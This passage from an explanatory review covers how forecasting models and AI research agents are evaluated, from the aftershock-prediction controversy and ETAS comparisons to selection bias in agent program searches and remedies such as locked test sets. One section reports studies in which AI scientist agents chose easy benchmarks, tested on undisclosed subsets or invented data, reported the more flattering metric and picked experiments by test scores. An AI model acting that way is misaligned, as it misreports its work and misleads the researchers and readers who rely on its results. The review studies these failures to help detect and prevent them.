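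They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen cell with aftershocks than to a randomly chosen cell without. Guessing scores 0.5. The network scored 0.849, and the baseline, the classic Coulomb criterion, scored 0.583. The Coulomb criterion predicts aftershocks where the mainshock pushed faults closer to slipping. *Nature*, which published the paper, wrote in a news story that AI "nails" aftershock prediction.

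Rajiv Shah, a data scientist at DataRobot, reran the analysis and suspected leakage. In *Stand Up for Best Practices*, Shah (2019) reports that the network scored much higher on the test data than on its own training data, which is unusual. In his code repository, *aftershocks issues*, a network trained on 1,500 rows of data also gives similar results to the original, which used 4.7 million. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, telling Shah that its authors cared mainly about insight into the natural world, not the details of algorithm design. According to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), DeVries and her co-author Brendan Meade replied that his concerns had no scientific foundation, and that they were earthquake scientists who had set out to learn about aftershock patterns and had done so.

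The high test score is weak evidence of leakage, because leakage normally raises the test score towards the training score, not past it. The test data came from only 57 mainshocks, so they may have included easier ones. Shah's result with 1,500 rows weakens the case for a deep network more, because it suggests that the pattern was simple enough to learn from very little data.

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, showed how simple it was. They replaced the network with logistic regression, which is equivalent to a network with a single node:

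probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ x))

Here x is the sum of the absolute stress components, and β₀ and β₁ are the only adjustable numbers. This model's AUC was 0.85, the same as the network's. A model with two adjustable numbers can memorise almost nothing, so leakage probably doesn't explain either score.

They then dropped stress altogether and used the distance r from the fault rupture and the average slip d on the fault, both in metres. The expression in brackets became

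10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ r + 1.16 log₁₀ d

and the AUC rose slightly, to 0.86. The probability is 0.5 where this expression equals zero, which works out at r = 24 km × √d. For a fault that slipped 1 m, the model therefore flags every cell within about 24 km, and for a slip of 4 m every cell within about 49 km. This agrees with what seismologists already knew, that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the rupture.

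An AUC of 0.85 makes all of these models look better than they are. At a threshold of 0.5, only 5.4% of the cells that the network or the simpler models flagged had an aftershock. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random cell with an aftershock above a random cell without one, so it doesn't depend on how rare aftershock cells are. Suppose 150 of 10,000 cells have aftershocks, and a model flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It flags 120 cells correctly and 1,970 wrongly, so about 94% of the cells it flags have no aftershock.

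The network's apparent gain came from the choice of baseline. Mignan and Broccardo point out that members of the same team had already obtained an AUC of about 0.85 from simple stress measures in 2017. Against that result, the network's gain in AUC was zero instead of 0.27. The Coulomb baseline may also have been set up badly. Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*, speculates that it would also score about 0.85 if the calculation assumed the mainshock released all the regional stress.

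*Nature* published the critique in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Meade replied that a core result of the original paper was that a simpler model could approximate the network. This is a fair defence of the physics, since the paper did identify simple stress measures that explained most of the network's output, but it doesn't support the claim that deep learning had improved the forecasts.

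Weak baselines are common in earthquake forecasting. In a review of 77 neural-network studies, Mignan and Broccardo found that only 47% compared their model with any baseline. Of those that did, 78% used other machine-learning methods and 22% used randomised data or earthquakes occurring at a constant rate. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting*, extended the survey to 141 papers. The share with a baseline rose to 66.9%, but most baselines were still of these kinds.

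### Busy weeks in Central Asia

A better baseline for earthquake rates is ETAS, the Epidemic-Type Aftershock Sequence model, which agencies in several countries use for public forecasts. It treats every earthquake as a possible trigger of others. In its simplest form, the expected rate at time t is

rate = μ + Σ K e^(a(mᵢ − M_c)) ÷ (t − tᵢ + c)ᵖ

where μ is a constant background rate, M_c is the completeness magnitude, and the sum runs over all earlier earthquakes, with magnitudes mᵢ and times tᵢ. The number a sets how much more activity a larger earthquake triggers, K sets the overall amount, and c and p set how fast it dies away. Versions that also forecast location add a term that shrinks with distance.

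Igilik's study compares ETAS with a neural network on weekly counts of earthquakes of magnitude 4.5 or more. It revises Igilik's earlier preprint and withdraws or corrects many of its claims. Igilik used AI assistants, mainly Claude Code, to write and test code, rerun the analysis and draft the text. The study divides the region into 17 cells of 3° by 3° and tests the models on 144 weeks from 2021 to 2023, which gives 2,448 cell-weeks. Six of these, in five weeks, had three or more earthquakes.

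ETAS forecast 123.8 earthquakes in total, close to the 121 observed. But its forecasts implied only 0.72 busy cell-weeks, about an eighth of the six that occurred. Igilik calculated the probability of a busy cell-week under each forecast and combined these into an exact distribution for the total number of busy cell-weeks. If the ETAS forecasts were right, a count as extreme as six would have a probability of 0.00009. This test assumes that cell-weeks are independent, but a block bootstrap that resampled whole weeks gave an interval of 2.0 to 11.9 for the observed count, which also excludes 0.72. The shortfall is therefore real, although its size could range from about threefold to seventeenfold.

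The cause is the Poisson distribution, which describes independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. Earthquakes come in clusters, so their counts vary more. The negative binomial distribution allows for this with one extra number, the dispersion α:

variance = mean + α × mean²

If the mean is 0.2 earthquakes a week, a Poisson forecast gives a 0.11% chance of three or more in a week. Setting the dispersion parameter α to 5 doubles the variance from 0.2 to 0.4 and raises that chance to 1.6%, about 14 times as high. Adding one dispersion parameter to ETAS raised its expected number of busy cell-weeks to 4.45, which is consistent with the six observed.

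ETAS failed here even though it models clustering. The forecast used only earthquakes from before each week began, so it ignored aftershocks of earthquakes during the week. When Igilik simulated those aftershocks too, ETAS gave 5.47 busy cell-weeks, though it then overestimated the total number of earthquakes by about a quarter.

The conclusion also depends on the thresholds chosen. If two earthquakes are enough to make a week busy, there were 11 busy cell-weeks and plain ETAS implied 7.6, a difference the test does not reject. Lowering the magnitude cut-off to 3.0, as the original preprint did, shrinks the shortfall for weeks with three or more earthquakes from a factor of 8.3 to 2.8, so using the incomplete catalogue hid much of the problem.

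### One cell-week behind the network's advantage

The original preprint reported that the network beat a linear model. The revised study confirms this, finding that the network's error was 6.6% lower over five test years when both models had the same inputs about past activity. But the network could also learn a separate description of each cell, while the linear model had no term for cells that are always more active than others. When Igilik gave the linear model an intercept for each cell, a constant that sets the cell's usual level, the network's advantage fell to 3.4% (p = 0.57), and it did better in only two of the five years.

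Even that 3.4% came from one of 4,420 cell-weeks. One cell had recorded no earthquakes above 4.5 from 2010 to 2019, so the linear model forecast almost exactly zero for it, 10⁻⁹ a week. Then two occurred in one week in April 2020. The study measured error by the Poisson deviance, which for an observed count y and a forecast μ is

2 × [y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)]

With y = 2 and μ = 10⁻⁹, this comes to 81.7, enough to raise the linear model's average error for the whole year from 0.395 to 0.487. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7% worse than the linear model. The problem was how the linear model handled a cell with no history. Igilik did not try pulling extreme intercepts towards the average, which is a standard remedy.

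The results also depended on random starting values. A neural network begins training from random numbers, which a programmer can fix by choosing a "seed", and different seeds give somewhat different models. The original preprint used one seed. When Igilik repeated its main comparisons with five seeds, five of the six reported effects changed sign depending on the seed.

The comparison between the network and ETAS with dispersion remains unsettled. ETAS had the better average score by 0.0032, where scores are based on the logarithm of the probability each model gave to what happened. The p-value was 0.043, just under the usual 0.05 limit, but with 144 weeks of data the test has 80% power only if the difference is at least about 0.0045. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of weeks, so 80% power for a difference of 0.0032 would take about 285 weeks, or five and a half years.

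### A blind test dominated by one earthquake

In September 2026 Igilik froze the code, wrote down predictions of how the models would do on new data, and then downloaded the earthquakes from January 2024 onwards. Every model was fitted to data up to the end of 2023. The new period covered 141 weeks and contained 200 earthquakes and seven busy cell-weeks. The test was pseudo-prospective because the earthquakes had already happened, and the author must have known about the largest of them. The written predictions are not public, but freezing the code prevented the author from adjusting it after seeing the scores.

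The table gives the number of busy cell-weeks that each forecast implied, with the p-value in brackets.

| Forecast | 2021–2023 (6 occurred) | 2024–2026 (7 occurred) |
|---|---|---|
| ETAS, Poisson | 0.72 (0.00009) | 0.39 (0.0000003) |
| ETAS with dispersion | 4.45 (0.58) | 4.16 (0.25) |
| ETAS with aftershocks during the week | 5.47 (0.93) | 5.16 (0.52) |
| Linear model, Poisson | 0.54 (0.000006) | 12.2 (0.00000003) |
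| Linear model with dispersion | 4.84 (0.71) | 15.2 (0.003) |
| Network with dispersion | 1.99–8.55 across seeds (0.031–0.85) | 5.84 (0.74) |

Igilik concludes that the result for busy weeks held up, which is true for ETAS. Its Poisson version again implied far too few busy weeks, and adding dispersion again corrected this. The Poisson linear model also failed both times, but in opposite directions, so its second failure doesn't support the original finding. Passing the test is also weak evidence of accuracy, because with seven busy cell-weeks, any forecast from about 3 to 14 would have passed.

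Three of the written predictions failed:

- Igilik expected ETAS to forecast between 70% and 130% of the total number of earthquakes, and it forecast 64%.
- The network's error was supposed to stay within 3% of that of the linear model with cell intercepts, but it was 48% lower.
- The version of ETAS with aftershocks during the week was supposed to overestimate the total by 10–40%, but it forecast 20% too few.

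A single magnitude 7.0 earthquake on 22 January 2024 explains most of this. Its cell had 45 earthquakes above magnitude 4.5 in one week and eight in the next, while the largest weekly count in the training data was 22. The linear models forecast the logarithm of the count, so adding to an input multiplies the forecast. If ten extra recent earthquakes double the forecast, 100 extra multiply it by about a thousand. With inputs larger than any in training, the linear model with dispersion forecast up to 9,957 earthquakes in one cell in one week, and the version with cell intercepts forecast up to 685. The network never forecast more than 2.1, which was far too low after the earthquake but a much smaller error.

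ETAS failed differently, because its fitted aftershocks died away too fast. Igilik had fitted the model separately to each cell, and this cell had only 30 earthquakes in 14 years, none above magnitude 6.1. After the week with 45 earthquakes, the model forecast 0.076 earthquakes for a week that had eight. Fitting ETAS to a whole region would have included more large sequences, so these results are weak evidence about the version that agencies use.

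From May 2024 onwards, all the models' errors were within about 6% of each other. The ranking in the blind test therefore depends on one aftershock sequence, and a different large earthquake might have produced a different ranking. The study covers one region and one catalogue, and Igilik presents its effect sizes as examples rather than constants.

### Other comparisons of neural models with ETAS

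Larger catalogues are a more demanding test of ETAS. Stockman and colleagues compared it with five neural models on Californian data from 1971 to 2021, including some catalogues with tens of thousands of small earthquakes. None of the five outperformed ETAS. For ETAS and two of the neural models, they also simulated each day 10,000 times and checked whether the observed number of earthquakes was plausible. A perfect model would pass on about 95% of days. ETAS passed on 88–96%, depending on the catalogue. One neural model passed on 69–86%, and the other on 0.5–88%.

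Earlier papers had reported good results for all five models, but none had compared them with ETAS. Several used the Japanese dataset, which omits November 2010 to December 2011, the period containing the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake and most of its aftershocks. Sequences of this kind matter most to the public, and neural models do worst on them. In the Californian tests, the models came closest to ETAS in quiet periods and fell behind after large earthquakes.

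The comparison is somewhat unfair to the neural models, which received no magnitudes and in some cases used only the last 20 earthquakes, whereas ETAS uses the magnitude of every earlier event. The benchmark therefore shows that these five designs perform worse than ETAS, but not that neural networks in general must.

More recent designs do better. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) presents QuakeGen, which generates maps of future earthquakes much as an AI image generator makes pictures. Zhu trained it on sequences from 1990 to 2023 and tested it on 80 from 2024 and 2025. The baseline was the USGS's operational aftershock model, which spreads aftershocks in a broad halo around the mainshock. QuakeGen typically gave the places where aftershocks occurred about four times as much probability as the baseline did over the first three hours, and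 about twice as much over 30 days. This advantage is large and consistent enough to be convincing, although the 80 sequences may include some earthquakes twice because Zhu kept separate records from two agencies.

QuakeGen's lead over ETAS is less certain. QuakeGen scored higher on both timing and location in daily forecasts for two parts of southern California. But Zhu's ETAS forecasts, like Igilik's, left out aftershocks of earthquakes that occurred during the forecast period. They predicted only 80% of the observed number of earthquakes over one day and 63% over seven, which lowers the timing score. When Zhu included those aftershocks in ETAS simulations of eight sequences, the two models performed about equally. Zhu correctly says that QuakeGen "matches" ETAS. This is still notable because a single QuakeGen model did as well as ETAS models tuned to each area.

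Another approach gives the ETAS forecast to a neural network as an input. In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a hybrid of this kind had the best timing score on all five Californian catalogues. It did not consistently improve magnitude forecasts, for which the Gutenberg–Richter law was best on four of the five. The hybrid also received earthquakes below magnitude 3.0, while ETAS received only those above it. Xiong and colleagues justify this by ETAS's need for a complete catalogue. The ability to use incomplete data is a real advantage, but the hybrid's gain comes partly from the extra data. In their detailed study of an Italian sequence, the hybrid's lead shrank as they removed small earthquakes, and ETAS often matched or beat it once the magnitude cut-off passed about 2.3.

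Simulation can supply as many earthquakes as a modeller wants, but a test on them measures how well a model predicts the simulator's output, not real earthquakes. *Nowcasting earthquakes with QuakeGPT off Hokkaido and Tohoku, Japan* (2026) describes a network trained on a simulated catalogue of 1,000 years. The simulator was an ETAS model fitted to earthquakes from 2023 to 2026, so the catalogue contains little information about the region beyond what those few years provided. The last 100 simulated years were set aside for testing, with persistence as a baseline. Beating persistence on those years would show that the network had learned some of the behaviour of ETAS, but not that it forecasts better than ETAS, because no forecast can improve on the model that generated the data.

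### A linear baseline for climate emulators

Climate emulators have had a similar problem with baselines. Lütjens and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Internal Variability on Benchmarking Deep Learning Climate Emulators*, examined ClimateBench, a standard test in which emulators predict a climate model's regional output from greenhouse-gas and aerosol emissions. Their baseline, linear pattern scaling, multiplies global average warming by a fixed number for each place. It beat ClimaX, a deep-learning model with about 100 million parameters, on three of the four variables, including temperature and rainfall.

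The result for rainfall was surprising, because rainfall responds to warming less linearly than temperature does. Lütjens and colleagues traced it to the small number of simulations. ClimateBench averages only three runs of the climate model for each emissions pathway, which leaves a lot of random variation, and the deep networks fitted some of it. Averaging 50 runs cuts this noise by a factor of about four. With 50 runs, pattern scaling was still better for temperature, but a deep network could beat it on rainfall. When data are too scarce, a simple baseline can outperform a deep network even if the true relationship is complex.

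### Eruption forecasts at Whakaari

Volcanologists have even fewer events. An eruption of Whakaari, an island volcano in New Zealand, killed 22 people in December 2019. In *Evaluation of short-term probabilistic eruption forecasting at Whakaari, New Zealand*, Dempsey and colleagues (2022) built a warning system that searches seismic recordings for patterns that preceded earlier eruptions. The system could have warned of six of seven eruptions, with warnings in force 14 days a year. During a warning, the chance of an eruption within 48 hours was about 8%.

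A hit rate of six eruptions in seven has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 99.6%. Random warnings covering fourteen days a year, or about 4% of the time, would catch 0.3 of the seven eruptions on average. The system is clearly better than that, even though it was developed after the eruptions had happened. But random warnings are an easy baseline to beat, as is the average eruption rate, which Dempsey and colleagues used to measure skill. A harder baseline would be a simple rule that issues a warning whenever the volcano's ground vibration passes a fixed level. If the complex system caught six eruptions and the simple rule caught five, seven eruptions would be far too few to tell which was better.

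## Selection: what happens when an agent tries many analyses on the same data

A warning system with a true hit rate of 50% will catch nine or more of ten floods about 1% of the time. If an agent builds 100 such systems and their results are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one of them does this well. Anyone who sees only that system's score will think the system is excellent. This problem is worse for agents than for human researchers because agents can make hundreds of attempts overnight. Small test sets also make it worse.

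### Why the best of many scores is too high

A test score combines a model's true skill with luck, and choosing the highest score favours models that were lucky. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random between two equally likely answers. On n independent test cases, their accuracies average 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. The expected value of the highest score is roughly

average + c × standard deviation

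where c is about 1.5 for 10 models, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. With 50 test cases the standard deviation is 7.1 percentage points, so the best of the 1,000 models scores about 73% on average. With 10,000 cases it is 0.5 points, and the best model scores under 52%. Because c grows slowly, even a short search does much of the damage. The best of just ten guessing models scores about 61% on 50 cases.

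The models in a real search are rarely independent, because most are variations on a few ideas and get the same cases right. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the gain from selection is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9, the best of 1,000 guessing models scores about 57% on 50 cases instead of 73%. Luck shared by all the models doesn't affect which one wins, but it does affect the winner's score, so the ordinary uncertainty of a small test remains. Correlation among the test cases increases the gain from selection, because it lowers the effective sample size.

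Models in a real search also differ in skill. Suppose 100 models have true accuracies that average 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. With 50 test cases, the highest score is about 79% on average, but the model with that score has a true accuracy of only about 63%. With 10,000 cases, the highest score is 67.6% and that model's true accuracy is 67.4%. The small test set therefore overstates the selected model's accuracy by about 16 points, and that model is about 4 points less accurate than the one selected with 10,000 cases.

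### How a score guides a program search

Google's Empirical Research Assistant, the search system behind Flowracle, uses scores throughout the search as well as at the end. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe the procedure, which *Nature* published in May 2026:

1. Run a first program and record its score.
2. Give every program so far a priority, which is its rank by score plus a bonus. The bonus is (1/number of programs) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + visits to this program), where a program's visits count itself and all its descendants.
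3. Take the program with the highest priority and give its code and score to a language model, which writes one new version.
4. Run the new version, score it and add it to the tree.
5. Repeat steps 2–4, then return the program with the highest score.

The bonus sends the search back to promising programs it has rarely developed, so it doesn't get stuck on one line of work. Scores usually level off after 300 to 1,000 programs.

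Step 5 picks the best of many scores, which introduces the bias described above. Step 3 adds to the problem because a change that helped only by luck can be passed on to hundreds of later programs. The search is adaptive, meaning that earlier results on the same data determine what it tries next. A researcher who fixes 1,000 models in advance can easily work out how well the best would do by luck and correct for it, but no correction that simple exists for an adaptive search.

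*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that adaptive choice can greatly inflate measured accuracy even with a large test set. The researchers simulated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 predictors made of random noise. Their simulated analyst kept predictors whose correlation with the outcome had the same sign in both sets and exceeded 0.01 in size, then combined 500 of them by vote. Accuracy on the held-out cases was over 63%, although no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

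A short calculation reproduces this figure. With 10,000 cases, correlations due to noise have a standard deviation of 0.01, and those above 0.01 average about 0.015. Adding 500 of these predictors shifts the vote towards the right answer by 500 × 0.015, or about 7.6, while the vote's standard deviation is √500, or 22.4. A shift of 0.34 standard deviations gives the right answer 63% of the time. With 400 held-out cases, the same calculation gives about 96%. This analyst's method does much more damage than selecting the best of 1,000 complete models could, because it uses the held-out data to choose each of the 500 predictors.

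A better search can improve an agent's score by finding a better analysis or by fitting the data used for selection more closely. Aygün and colleagues compared their tree search with generating many separate programs and keeping the best. On a disease-forecasting task with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the language model, the error score was 72.7 with tree search and 92.4 with the best of the separate programs. They measured both scores on the validation data used to choose the programs, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better forecasting.

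### The held-out data in Google's environmental tasks

*Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) lists the six fields in the *Nature* tests: genomics, public health, satellite imagery, neuroscience, general time-series forecasting and mathematics. Only the satellite task was chiefly environmental. The programs assigned every pixel of an image to one of 17 land-cover classes. They were trained on a random 80% of the images and tested on the other 420. The three best programs scored above 0.80 on a measure of overlap between predicted and true areas, well above the results in recent papers.

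The description of this task mentions no separate validation images, so the 420 test images may also have guided the search. The resulting bias is probably modest. If scores for single images have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 420 images has a standard error of about 0.01. Picking the best of 500 programs whose scores have a correlation of 0.9 with each other would then inflate its score by about 0.01, or possibly more if earlier scores guided which programs were tried next. The random split is a separate weakness, because it doesn't test the programs on new regions.

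The genomics task had a much better design. The search used one sample of 20,000 cells, the researchers chose among repeated searches with another 20,000, and they measured final performance on six other datasets. The public-health task, which forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions, also had separate validation and test periods, but the researchers compared many strategies using only six weeks for validation and three for testing. Fourteen strategies beat the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the three test weeks.

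Three weeks across 52 states and territories, with four forecasts each, give 624 forecasts, but these are not independent tests because an epidemic often rises or falls in many states at once. Rankings from such a short test can be unstable. Google's main model had a lower average error score than the combined forecast over the whole season (26 against 29), but a higher one in the three test weeks (14.39 against 12.85). The best strategy in the test weeks had ranked second in validation, so its lead was probably not all luck. Google Research (2026) reports that the company has submitted weekly forecasts in real time since November 2025 and has ranked at or near the top for flu and COVID-19. This is stronger evidence, because nobody could have selected a model using data that did not yet exist.

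Two later environmental projects had cleaner tests than the satellite task. In one, Google Research used the system to build a neural network that estimates carbon dioxide from a weather satellite. *Quantification of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the Geostationary Operational Environmental Satellite* (Sonabend-W, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) describes training the network on about 3.1 million measurements made by dedicated satellites from 2017 to 2023 and reserving all of 2024 for testing. The test also included five ground stations, which helps because a search that rewarded agreement with the dedicated satellites could have reproduced their errors. However, the 1.6 million satellite test pixels all come from one year, and the main comparison of a dedicated satellite with the ground stations had only 22 overpasses.

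Flowracle's agents never saw the five test years, so selection inflated the validation scores but not the published comparison with Bulletin 120. Selection may still have made the system worse than it could have been. Lopez-Gomez and colleagues list settings such as 0.6525 for how far to relax the restraint on extreme forecasts, and 4.2 for how strongly to favour the more accurate of the model's three parts. Nine validation years are too few to determine a setting to four digits. If the search chose these values, they partly reflect chance features of those years.

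### Tests of two AI scientists on an invented task

Agents that run a whole study can select results at more points. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two such agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2. The paper *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes that agent's tree search, which, like Google's, builds further experiments on the best-performing code.

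Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the language models could not have learned the answers in training. Each case is a sequence of coloured shapes that a hidden rule labels "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The researchers controlled the rules and the difficulty, and could flip some of the labels to limit the accuracy a model could legitimately reach. They looked for four kinds of failure.

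The first was choosing easy benchmarks. The agents had to pick four of 20 datasets, whose names hid their difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices fairly evenly until the researchers showed it the best previous score on each dataset. The share of its choices from the easiest fifth then rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

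To test for data leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels. A model that has learned the true rule perfectly can then score only 80% or 70%, and a higher score suggests that it has seen the test labels. Six of 40 runs exceeded the limit, including three at 100%. The generated code showed that the agents had got these scores by testing on part of the data or on new data they had made up, not by seeing the test labels. They sometimes did not say so in the paper. Agent Laboratory's one score above the limit, 71% against 70%, came from a subset. On 500 cases, chance alone would move the score by about two points.

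Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system peeked at the test data during training. The published summary of a talk by one of them, *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents* (Kasirzadeh, 2025), says the opposite, as does the transcript. The paper is the better source because it reports every run and what the code did, while the talk gives no further evidence. But the experiment could detect peeking only if it pushed a score over the limit. Many runs scored only 50–60%, so a little peeking in those would have gone unnoticed.

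The third possible failure was reporting only the more flattering of two equally valid accuracy measures. What Agent Laboratory reported depended mostly on which measure the instructions listed first. When the measure that gives more weight to varied shapes came first, it reported only that one in all 20 runs, even when the other was higher. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both, but in three of ten runs it left out the colour measure when that was the lower one. Three runs are too few to show that it favours the higher score. The AI Scientist reported neither requested measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss.

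### Selecting on swapped test scores

The fourth failure was selecting results by their test scores. Both agents have a scoring step in which a language model reviews finished experiments and picks the most promising. Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 research projects, choosing them so that they ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so that the best experiment on training and validation data had the worst test score. An agent that ignored test scores would choose the same experiments as before. The table shows how often each agent chose each experiment in 200 trials per condition.

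| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

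The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment with the original scores, but chose it about half the time when that experiment had the best test score. This change is too large to be luck, even though the 200 trials are ten repeats of each of 20 projects and so contain less information than 200 separate projects would.

A person might also distrust an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test. Choosing a model by its test score can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to then report that score as if it were independent. The mistake matters more when the test is small. If five equally good models have accuracies near 50% and independent random errors in their scores, choosing the best score adds about 0.6 percentage points with 10,000 test cases, as in this experiment, and about 8 with 50. Choosing this way could therefore be seriously misleading in flood forecasting even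 if it is almost harmless in image recognition.

The language models in these tests are now old. The researchers used each agent's default models, except that OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, replaced the retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing The AI Scientist's code. Newer models may follow instructions better and disclose more, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current agents. But selection on test scores depends partly on the agent's design. Any agent whose scoring step receives the test results can select on them, and a more capable one may find better ways to raise the score. The reliable fix is to keep those results out of the scoring step.

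### Detecting selection afterwards

Readers usually see only the finished paper, which may give no sign of the experiments that the agent discarded. Luo and colleagues measured how much this matters by having a language model, a May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, audit 200 projects for each kind of failure. Half of the projects in each set had the fault. The model's accuracy was 51.4% with the paper alone, about the same as guessing, and 74.0% when it also had the trace logs and the code.

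Accuracy improved most for data leakage, from 45.5% to 80.0%, probably because faulty data splitting is visible in code. For selection on test results, it rose from 53.5% to 70.0%. Leakage and misuse of measures were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so the researchers inserted examples by hand and changed the logs to match. Naturally occurring faults could be harder to find.

Despite its 74% accuracy, the auditor would also raise mostly false alarms if faults were uncommon. It found 78% of the faults but wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a given fault, 1,000 projects would produce about 78 correct flags and 270 false ones, so 22% of the flags would be right. An audit like this can help a human decide where to look, but it can't certify a result. The results do support the researchers' recommendation that journals require logs and code, because the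 auditor was almost useless without them.

### A locked test set

The simplest way to prevent selection on the test is to withhold the test data until the search has finished, then use them once. The scores must stay hidden from everyone who can still change the model, including the researchers who write the agent's instructions.

Flowracle's locked test used five years of the 45-year record, or 11%. If its developers now improve it in response to the 2021–2025 results, a new test of the same length will need data from 2026–2030. A locked test also removes only the bias from selection, not the uncertainty from having few cases. With 50 independent cases and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% interval still extends about 14 percentage points either way.

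### Nested cross-validation

When a record is too short to lock part of it away permanently, nested cross-validation can use every year for both purposes. Suppose a team has 45 years of data:

1. Divide the record into five blocks of nine years and set one block aside.
2. Run the entire search on the other 36 years, using further splits within them to score the candidates.
3. Test the winning program once on the nine years set aside.
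4. Start again with a different block, without carrying over any code or results, until each block has served as the test.
5. Average the five test scores.

Ordinary cross-validation doesn't protect against selection, because the same scores are used to choose the best program and to report its performance. In nested cross-validation, the years used for each test play no part in choosing the program. The average test score therefore estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the selection, as it does when predictors are selected afresh in each round. The team then runs that procedure on the full record to get a final model.

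The method takes more computing time but doesn't require permanently setting aside a block of data. Aygün and colleagues report 16.4 minutes of running time per program on the satellite task, so 500 programs would take 5.7 days on one processor and five complete searches about 28 days. Many processors can share this work. Making each search start afresh is harder. If a researcher learns from the first search that soil moisture helps and suggests it in the second, they have carried information between blocks. The usual precautions for time and space, such as gaps between neighbouring periods, still apply. If the team changes its search method after seeing the five scores, it is selecting on those scores too.

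### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues proposed a way to consult the same held-out data many times. The analyst can access the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout, which compares each model's training score with its held-out score. If the difference is within a threshold, to which the program adds random noise, it returns only the training score. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with noise added. It stops answering after it has returned a fixed number of held-out scores. The analyst learns little about the held-out data except when a model has overfitted, and the noise limits what the analyst learns then. In the simulation with 10,000 noise predictors, this method prevented the false score of 63%.

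The protection needs a lot of data. To answer m questions to within an error of τ, with a probability β of any failure and a budget of B overfitted models, the required number of held-out cases is proportional to

[ln(m/β) ÷ τ²] × min{B, √(B ln(ln(m/β)/τ))}

For 500 questions, an error of 5 points, a 5% chance of failure and a budget of ten, the formula gives about 27,000 cases. The formula leaves out a constant factor, so this is only a rough guide, and the simulation worked with less data than the proof requires. Environmental test sets of 50 events are still far too small. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes the same limit, noting that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set. The guarantee also assumes that cases are independent draws from one unchanging source, so it does not apply to most climate records.

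### Limits on queries

A second result in the same paper suits small datasets better because it does not assume independence. If an analyst has received k yes-or-no answers about the held-out data, the chance that the next test will mislead them is at most 2ᵏ times what it would have been with untouched data. Suppose a useless model has a 0.1% chance of passing a test on untouched data, after accounting for autocorrelation. After five answers, that chance is at most 3.2%, but after ten the bound exceeds 100% and no longer provides any guarantee.

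Teams that can't get a new test set for every version of a model can therefore set a pass mark in advance, allow an agent only a few attempts, and tell it only whether each one passed. An exact score reveals much more than a pass or fail, and a search that receives 500 exact scores has no useful guarantee of this kind. This approach requires a stricter test. With ten floods, a system with a 50% hit rate catches all of them about 0.1% of the time, so to keep the false-pass rate at 0.1%, a new system would have to catch all ten to pass.

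### Why large image benchmarks are a poor guide

Machine-learning researchers can reply that they have reused test sets for years without much harm. Dwork and colleagues themselves name ImageNet, an image-recognition competition, as a typical case of adaptive reuse. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new images by the original ImageNet procedure and retested existing models. Accuracy fell by 11–14 points, but the models ranked in nearly the same order, and larger gains on the old images went with larger gains on the new ones. The team concluded that the new images were probably somewhat harder, and that years of reuse explained little of the drop.

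This is good evidence that reuse need not ruin a benchmark, but ImageNet had advantages that environmental tests lack. Its usual test set has 50,000 images, so the score of a model with 75% accuracy has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. The best of 1,000 equally good, independent models would gain only about 0.6 points from luck. With 50 cases and the same accuracy, the standard deviation is 6 points. Improvements on ImageNet were also much larger than 0.2 points, so the ranking mostly reflected real differences. By contrast, a seasonal forecaster may be looking for an improvement of a few percent in a record with ten El Niños.

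Similarity among models probably helped too, since image classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. An agent's programs are often modified versions of one another, so its search should benefit in the same way. Picking the best of 1,000 related programs therefore inflates the score less than picking the best of 1,000 independent ones, but even at a correlation of 0.9, the best of 1,000 guessing models gains 7 points on 50 cases through selection alone.

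## Errors in analyses run by agents, and checks that need no new data

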